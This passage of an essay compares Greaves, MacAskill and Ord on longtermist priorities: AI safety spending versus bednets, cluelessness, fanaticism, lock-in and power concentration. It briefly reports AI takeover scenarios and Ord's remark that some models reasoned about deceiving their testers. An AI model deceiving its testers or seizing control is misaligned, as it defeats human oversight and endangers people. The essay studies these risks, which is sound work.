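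They call this combination unreasonable, though they accept that the issue is contentious. A 0.001% risk is hard to defend when the median researcher says 5%. It is easier to doubt that more spending would reduce the risk. AI companies might solve the problem anyway because they need their products to work, or the problem might be so hard that another billion dollars won't matter. But on the low estimate of future lives, even these pessimistic inputs give ten lives per $100. Bednets are the better choice only if you are pessimistic about what the money would achieve and also almost certain that people will never settle space or create digital minds.

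A subtler objection is that when evidence is this thin, a rational person should hold a range of probabilities rather than a single estimate, and should call one option better only if it comes out ahead on every probability in the range. Greaves and MacAskill reply that no reasonable range goes as low as 0.001 lives per $100. They are rightly less confident of this than they are that 0.001 would be a bad single estimate, because the comparison fails if even one number in the range is that low.

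They also argue that if no current project beats bednets, society could fund research to find one that does, or invest the money and wait for a better opportunity. This makes it harder to claim that nothing can be done for the far future, because a critic must also rule out future discoveries. But money invested until 2150 could not help prevent an ASI from taking power in 2050.

### Could AI safety work backfire?

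For years before the 2021 paper, Greaves had been writing about the danger of getting the direction of an effect wrong, which is worse than getting its size wrong.

In her 2016 paper *Cluelessness*, Greaves argues that the troubling choices are those where you have real reasons on both sides and can't tell how they balance. Trivial choices don't raise this problem, since their unforeseeable effects cancel in expectation. *Philosopher Hilary Greaves on moral cluelessness, population ethics* (Wiblin and Harris 2018) introduces her work with one such choice, whether to go back for a dollar of missing change.

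In her October 2020 talk "Evidence, Cluelessness and the Long Term", Greaves asked what happens after a bednet saves a child's life. The child gains perhaps sixty years. Later populations might be larger, because the child may grow up to have children, or smaller, because parents tend to have fewer children when fewer die. Greaves said she didn't know which, or whether a larger population would make the future better. But she expected the effects on population, over thousands of generations, to outweigh the child's sixty years.

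So cluelessness also undermines the case for the charity that is supposed to be the safe choice. Leaving these later effects out of the benchmark simplifies the comparison, but the charity still has them. Alexandrie and Eden (2025) argue in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* that reducing extinction risk isn't uniquely cost-effective in standard population models.

In the talk, Greaves went through five responses a donor could make: improve the analysis a little, give up on trying to do the most good, make bold guesses about everything, ignore whatever nobody can estimate, or choose projects that aim directly at the far future. She tentatively preferred the last. If most of the value lies in the far future, it makes sense to look for projects whose far-future effects we have at least some clue about, and she thought reducing extinction risk was one.

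But Greaves's worry about bold guesses is hard to avoid with AI. She imagined one donor spending a fifth of a salary to increase the population while another spends the same amount to decrease it, each acting on an arbitrary guess, so that their efforts cancel out. AI donors could easily do the same. One might pay for safety research at a leading AI company, hoping that it will build ASI carefully, while another pays for a campaign to stop the company from building it at all.

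Safety work could do harm in at least two ways. It could make AI systems more reliable and so more profitable, which would speed up the race to build stronger ones. It could also teach people how to make an ASI obedient, which is what the dictator in the entrenchment scenario needs. A commenter on *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* doubts that past efforts, apart from building up the field, have done more good than harm.

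Greaves and MacAskill reply that it would be "overly pessimistic" to think AI safety funding is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. That seems right as a default, since people who try to make something safer usually do better than chance. But they defend the claim in only a couple of sentences, and the comparison with bednets depends on it. Suppose $1 billion prevents 1% of AI catastrophes but causes another 0.9%. The net effect is a tenth of what they estimated, and AI safety spending still beats bednets by a factor of 400 on the restricted estimate. If it causes 1.1% instead, the same $100 causes a net loss of ten lives. The 4,000-fold margin doesn't protect against this, and the larger the future, the greater the loss.

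Greaves and MacAskill raise another reason for caution by imagining people in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the far future. These people probably wouldn't have thought of speeding up science, and might have tried to spread Christianity by force. We may be missing something just as important. Greaves and MacAskill reply that a decision can be rational given what you know now, even if you would choose differently once you understood more, and that you can set aside some probability for "all the other possibilities I haven't thought of". This is a good defense of the donor's rationality, but it gives less assurance that the donation will help.

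### Tiny probabilities

Even if the numbers are right, money spent on AI risk will almost certainly make no difference. Greaves and MacAskill compare saving a thousand people for sure with taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly save no one. Most people think it is permissible to save the thousand. Letting tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs determine what to do is called fanaticism, and Greaves and MacAskill regard it as one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

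Part of their answer is that the alternatives are bad too. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas start with a certain, fairly modest benefit, then repeatedly make the prize much bigger while lowering the probability of winning very slightly. Anyone who refuses to end up at the fanatical gamble must say that, at some step, no increase in the prize makes up for a tiny drop in the probability. That is an odd belief, and Beckstead and Thomas show that it leads to extreme risk aversion in some other cases.

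The AI probabilities may also be too large for acting on them to count as fanatical. People wear helmets and seat belts against risks of about one in a million, the risk of cycling 35 miles or driving 500, and nobody calls them fanatics. A society that spends $1 billion on AI safety has a one-in-100,000 chance of averting the catastrophe, which is ten times higher than those everyday risks.

A private donor has a much smaller chance of averting the catastrophe. A $10,000 gift is a hundred-thousandth of $1 billion, so its chance is one in ten billion. (The 2021 text has $10 billion here, which would make the chance one in 100 billion, but $1 billion fits the rest of the paper.) Greaves and MacAskill admit that few everyday decisions depend on probabilities this small. Their nearest example is putting on a seat belt for a one-mile drive, which lowers your risk of death by about one in a billion,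 and they doubt that people do it for that reason. They conclude that the worry about small probabilities may apply to individuals but not to societies, and they are inclined to distrust our intuitions about very small probabilities anyway.

Higher estimates of AI risk strengthen the case for spending on it, because they raise the chance that a given sum averts a catastrophe. At a 5% risk of catastrophe, $1 billion has a one-in-2,000 chance of averting one, and a $10,000 gift has a one-in-200-million chance. The chance of securing 10^24 future lives is lower still, because that also requires people to spread widely through space or create vast numbers of digital minds. The argument is least fanatical, meaning least dependent on tiny chances of enormous payoffs, for a government that uses the restricted estimate of future lives.

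Greaves and MacAskill end the paper by naming what they see as the weakest points in their case: the cost-effectiveness estimates for particular projects, how to deal with cluelessness, and whether relying on expected value is too fanatical. They call for more research on all three.

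## How Greaves's priorities compare with MacAskill's and Ord's

Even if the estimates are right and money for AI safety does far more good than money for bednets, that result covers only a few projects, at today's level of spending, for people who are free to choose between them. Many longtermists believe much more than this result would show.

Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, assume the premises of the standard argument, without claiming to be certain of them, and ask how much follows. Their answer is minimal longtermism, the view that philanthropists, talented people choosing careers and some policymakers should direct significantly more resources to existential risks from technology, for the sake of the far future. This could be true even if only work on those risks helps the far future, and even if the far future is irrelevant to most decisions. It could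 also be true if extra spending is justified only up to, say, 2% of world GDP.

Expansive longtermism drops all of these limits. It holds that many kinds of action greatly improve the far future, that effects on the far future determine which option is best in nearly every choice, and that this would stay true for decades even if more than half of world GDP were spent on longtermist work. Greaves and Tarsney think it may be true but find the arguments for it much more speculative. They add that they often lean in different directions, so their joint verdicts aren't necessarily Greaves's own.

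### What else might help the far future

Some projects reduce existential risk indirectly. Better forecasting could give people earlier warning of dangers from AI, and stronger health systems in poor countries could catch a pandemic sooner. Greaves and Tarsney find the case for giving some of this work more priority "highly plausible". They are less hopeful about popular goals such as education, because governments already spend so much on them that one more donor may add little.

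They also like patient philanthropy, which means investing money for a very long time so that later altruists can spend it. A government might seize the fund, or its managers might spend it badly. But hardly anyone invests on this timescale, so they think a bit more would very plausibly be an improvement.

They are not convinced by the case for speeding up economic growth. If welfare on Earth eventually levels off, faster growth now only means reaching that plateau sooner. It could also raise existential risk, for example by bringing powerful AI before the governments and companies that control it have developed better values. They find space settlement more promising, because the expansion of the universe puts more galaxies out of reach every year, so starting sooner could raise the plateau.

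Greaves and Tarsney are very uncertain about trying to improve moral values or political institutions permanently. People have fought over both for thousands of years, in hundreds of competing directions, so the field is crowded. Extinction has a clear mechanism that makes it last, but reforms do not, and any estimate of their benefits is mostly guesswork.

MacAskill had already pointed out in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that the case against this work also rests on guesses. Greaves and Tarsney reply that it may be wise to start out fairly confident that any given choice barely affects humanity's long-term prospects, and to let weak evidence change your mind only a little. That is sensible, but it also counts against spending on AI safety, because the evidence about what that money achieves is weak too.

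### Breakfast and world GDP

Most decisions don't offer a chance to fund work on existential risk. A transport minister can't give the bus budget to AI researchers, and everyday choices, such as what to eat for breakfast, don't include any option to reduce existential risk.

There may still be indirect effects. If you eat a nutritious breakfast, you work slightly better, the economy grows slightly faster, and this probably affects the far future, for better or worse. Since the future is so large, even that tiny difference might outweigh your enjoyment of the meal. Greaves and Tarsney call this argument suggestive but inconclusive. It is much stronger if work on existential risk is ten billion times better than the best near-term charity than if it is only ten or a hundred times better.

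The same ratio determines how much money the cause should get. Greaves and Tarsney illustrate this with a model in which the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion to existing spending. They assume the world spends 0.001% of GDP on existential risk, and that 4% of GDP, shared equally, would give everyone about $500 a year, the income of people in extreme poverty.

Suppose an extra dollar for existential risk does ten times as much good as a dollar given to someone that poor. Spending on risk could then grow tenfold, to 0.01% of GDP, before the two were equally valuable. The best ratio of consumption to risk spending is therefore 4% to 0.01%, or 400 to 1, so existential risk should get just under 0.25% of GDP. If the extra dollar does 10,000 times as much good, the ratio is 4% to 10%, and existential risk should get about 71% of GDP.

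On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, spending on AI does 4,000 times as much good as spending on bednets. If bednets and cash for the very poor did equal good, then under a model Greaves and Tarsney discuss, half of the world's income would go to existential risk, which is about where expansive longtermism begins. The same figures that make the case for AI spending look secure therefore make it hard to keep longtermism minimal, unless returns fall faster than the model assumes. Greaves and Tarsney say the evidence for the model is far from conclusive.

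A large share does not have to mean a grim life. They imagine one world in which most people work on asteroid defense, AI safety or counterterrorism and live on little more than rice and beans. In another, specialized projects like these soon run out, and the best remaining ways to reduce risk are good government, education and prosperity. They find the first world somewhat less plausible, because real people would burn out or rebel.

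### MacAskill on making good futures better

MacAskill shares Greaves's strong longtermism but is much more hopeful about changing values and institutions. *What We Owe the Future* discusses both moral change and preventing extinction and collapse. *Better Futures* (2025), his more recent essay series for Forethought, the research organization where he works, goes further. The series page presents improving the futures in which people survive as a complement to avoiding catastrophe.

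In *Introducing Better Futures*, the first essay in Forethought's series, MacAskill estimates that humanity has a more than 80% chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, but that the future would then be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. If the figures are exactly 80% and 10%, and the best feasible future is worth 100 points, removing all risk of catastrophe would add 2 points of expected value (a further 20% chance of a future worth 10). Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72 points (an 80% chance of gaining 90), which is 36 times as much.

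Nobody can solve either problem completely, so this shows how much there is to gain, not what a donation would achieve. MacAskill calls tractability the strongest argument against his view, so he claims only that the two kinds of work are "in the same ballpark" of priority.

MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, direct the same idea against a principle of Nick Bostrom's called Maxipok: when trying to do good impartially, maximize the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. They split the value of an action into two parts:

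(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b)

P_x is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe if you take the action, and P_b is the chance if you don't. K_x and K_b are the expected values of the future in each case, given that no catastrophe happens. The first part is the gain from making survival more likely, and the second is the gain from making the future better if we survive.

In their main example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of causing extinction this century. A strong world government would reduce this to zero, but its authoritarian rule would make the future 5% worse forever. If the future is worth 100, the government adds 1 point by preventing extinction and takes away 5 by making the future worse, for a net loss of 4. Someone following Maxipok would still choose the government. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, describes this as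 "saving the world in a way that makes it worse".

Greaves can agree with them about this case, because strong longtermism concerns all effects on the far future and her definition of existential catastrophe doesn't imply that smaller losses should be ignored. Bostrom can also be defended, because he offered Maxipok as a rule of thumb. A commenter on the forum version of *Against Maxipok* thinks it may still be useful in that role even if the strict version is false.

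Maxipok would be right if nearly every possible future were either wonderful or close to worthless. MacAskill and Assadi consider several reasons to believe this. One is that any decent civilization might eventually discover what is good and pursue it, though an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid hearing the arguments. Another is that there might be a low limit on how good a future can be, which most surviving civilizations would reach. But there seems to be no comparable limit on how bad a future can be, so terrible futures could still differ enormously in value.

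Or perhaps the best use of resources is thousands of times better than almost any other, which would make every future that misses it nearly worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi don't know whether this is true. They point out that different groups may divide up the stars, in which case the share devoted to the best use could be anything from none to all.

In Wiblin's interview *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (2026), recorded in February, MacAskill says one current priority is the character that companies give their AI models, because people will hand over more and more decisions to these models. A few employees may be deciding how the models will behave during an attempted coup. Another priority is to keep power widely distributed. He would prefer several democracies to build superintelligence together, since they are unlikely to all become authoritarian.

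MacAskill acknowledges that some people who worry about existential risk want power concentrated so that someone can steer the world through the dangerous period. He doesn't think this view is insane, but he thinks any single ruler would probably have mistaken values, and that people who seize total power are often much worse than average. He aims instead for what he calls viatopia, a society that can guide itself toward a very good future without first agreeing on what that future is.

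### Ord on existential risk

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimates a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. Unaligned AI is the largest risk at one in ten, followed by pandemics at one in 30, while nuclear war and climate change are each at one in 1,000. His AI figure is a hundred times the 0.1% that Greaves and MacAskill use, but theirs is a deliberate minimum. In a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Ord warns that his numbers are meant only to show the right order of magnitude.

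Ord also relies less on the far future. He argues that a catastrophe would be terrible for people alive today and would betray the earlier generations who built what we inherited. He also appeals to civic virtues such as prudence, and to the possibility that humans are the only intelligent beings in the universe. Someone can accept any of these arguments and still reject strong longtermism.

In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said that none of his risk estimates had moved far since 2020, though he had revised the details behind them. He found the picture for AI mixed. Language models had absorbed a great deal about human values from text and weren't inherently agents pursuing goals, and governments were paying attention, but the largest technology companies had begun racing each other.

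By November 2025, Ord was somewhat less reassured. In the podcast *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), he explained that companies now also train language models by rewarding success at tasks, which makes them behave more like agents, and that some models had reasoned about how to deceive their testers. He considered the risk less speculative than in 2020 but still respected experts who think people exaggerate it.

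Ord goes further in Wiblin's interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), recorded on July 2. He wants a moratorium on superintelligence that would last until society found a compelling reason to lift it. His median date for AI capable of taking over the world is 2038, with an 80% range from about three years to more than a hundred. He doesn't give a new figure for existential risk.

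Ord cares about institutions too, mainly because they could keep existential risk low. He calls this goal "existential security" and thinks it will take decades of work on norms and treaties. MacAskill's viatopia also requires very low existential risk, but adds conditions about who holds power and how people make major decisions.

### Dictatorships and mediocre futures

AI-backed dictatorship is a danger on all three views. MacAskill puts it near the top of his list. Ord's definition of existential catastrophe covers it because permanent tyranny would destroy humanity's potential, and in the 2026 interview he warns that self-improving AI could give its first owner an overwhelming lead. Greaves hasn't published a ranking, but her definition includes permanent totalitarian rule, and the entrenchment scenario in her paper with MacAskill is an example of such rule. It is reasonable to infer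 that preventing it is among her priorities.

The three differ more over futures that are merely mediocre. In one such future, people survive in freedom and comfort, but whoever reaches the stars first wastes most of them, leaving the future only a tenth as good as it could have been. This might count as an existential catastrophe on Ord's definition, because most of humanity's potential is gone. Greaves and Tarsney note that even a happy civilization that never leaves Earth counts as one in the broad sense of the term common in the literature.

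In her definition, Greaves measures losses against what people can currently expect. If we should already expect a mediocre future, then arriving at one doesn't count as a loss. MacAskill's complaint is that people could still have done far better.

MacAskill and Assadi propose a much lower threshold than Greaves's 50% or 90%. They want longtermists to work on "grand challenges", events where the surrounding decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. A one-in-1,000 chance of extinction would reduce that value by about the same amount, so the proposal is still a serious one. Their examples include the rights of digital beings and the rules for dividing up space.

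### Can anyone predict lock-in?

Changing the definition helps only if people can predict what will last. MacAskill and Assadi describe two ways values or institutions could become permanent. A superintelligence could enforce a constitution forever, as in the entrenchment scenario. Or distant star systems might be so easy to defend that whoever settles them first keeps them. MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction.

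In an online discussion, Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), MacAskill called lock-in "quite a bit more likely" than extinction. Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at the Global Priorities Institute, replied that his gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely, but that he hadn't thought about it much and that a lot depends on what counts as lock-in.

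Michelle Hutchinson, who considers herself a longtermist, thinks longtermists have moved toward MacAskill's position. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) says they now worry much more about extreme concentration of power. She suggests several good reasons for this: alignment looks more promising than it did ten years ago, AI is advancing slowly enough for people to plan a power grab but too fast for governments to keep up, and American politics is in worse shape than she expected.

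Other reasons for the shift are weaker. Power grabs are easier to discuss with the public than extinction, and events at OpenAI have made them vivid. Hutchinson still isn't sure that the two risks are comparable, because most attempts to shape the distant future fail.

In a reply to Greaves, MacAskill estimated a less than 1% chance that some event before 2100 will stop Earth-originating life from ever reaching the stars. In the 2025 symposium, he had given a rough estimate of 1–5% for the irreversible loss of intelligent life on Earth this century. Since that loss would also prevent settlement, his estimate seems to have fallen. He put the chance at more than 50% that an event will meaningfully change the long-term value of civilization, although he expects fewer such changes to be predictable.

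He also thinks humanity would probably survive an AI takeover, perhaps with 80% probability or more. Keeping people alive would take a tiny fraction of the solar system's resources, so an AI with even a slight preference for doing so would let humanity survive. Several people in the two discussions disagree. One of them, the AI safety campaigner Greg Colbourn, estimated that without a global moratorium, there is about a 90% chance that misaligned superintelligence destroys the whole biosphere this century.

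MacAskill sees AI safety as mostly about who guides the future. This creates a problem for anyone who gives AI takeover top priority but doubts that values and institutions can last, because the long-term case against a badly designed AI ruler assumes that its goals will last. MacAskill and Assadi point out that if only the end of civilization has permanent effects, longtermists have little reason to work on AI alignment, since civilization would continue under the AI.

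Greaves and Tarsney can reply that an AI ruler has a mechanism that would make it last, while ordinary political reform does not. That is a good reason to doubt that campaigning for democracy today will matter in a million years, but a weak reason to ignore the constitution that a superintelligence will enforce, since the same mechanism would preserve a mediocre constitution just as it would preserve a cruel one.

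Tarsney's point about delayed takeovers also applies to reforms, since even a permanent reform might have happened anyway. Vasco Grilo, another of Hutchinson's commenters, cites the European Union's ban on battery cages for hens, which he thinks campaigners probably brought forward by only three to ten years. MacAskill can show that work on an AI constitution is different only if there is a real deadline after which nobody can correct a mistake.

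For now, the change in emphasis is clearer than any change in spending. MacAskill estimates that AI safety still gets ten to a hundred times as much money and labor, adjusted for quality, as work on AI-enabled concentration of human power. In February 2026, he asked attendees at an existential security summit to rank nine areas, and 16 answered. Concentration of power came first, misaligned AI second, AI wellbeing and rights seventh, and space governance last. The sample is tiny and people chose whether to respond, but even in this group, preventing tyranny has far more support than improving mediocre futures.

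### If strong longtermism is false

The three sets of priorities also differ in how much they depend on concern for the far future, and Ord's depend on it least. A 1% chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths among people alive today, according to 80,000 Hours' summary of the 2026 interview. Someone could want to prevent those deaths without caring about the far future.

If Greaves and MacAskill's far-future case fails, AI safety may still be worth funding for the sake of present people, but only if the risk is higher than the 0.1% they assume. Of MacAskill's newer priorities, preventing a dictatorship and giving AI models a good character would protect people now alive, but deciding who gets the distant stars would do very little for them. MacAskill accepts that special obligations to the present generation generally favor work on survival.
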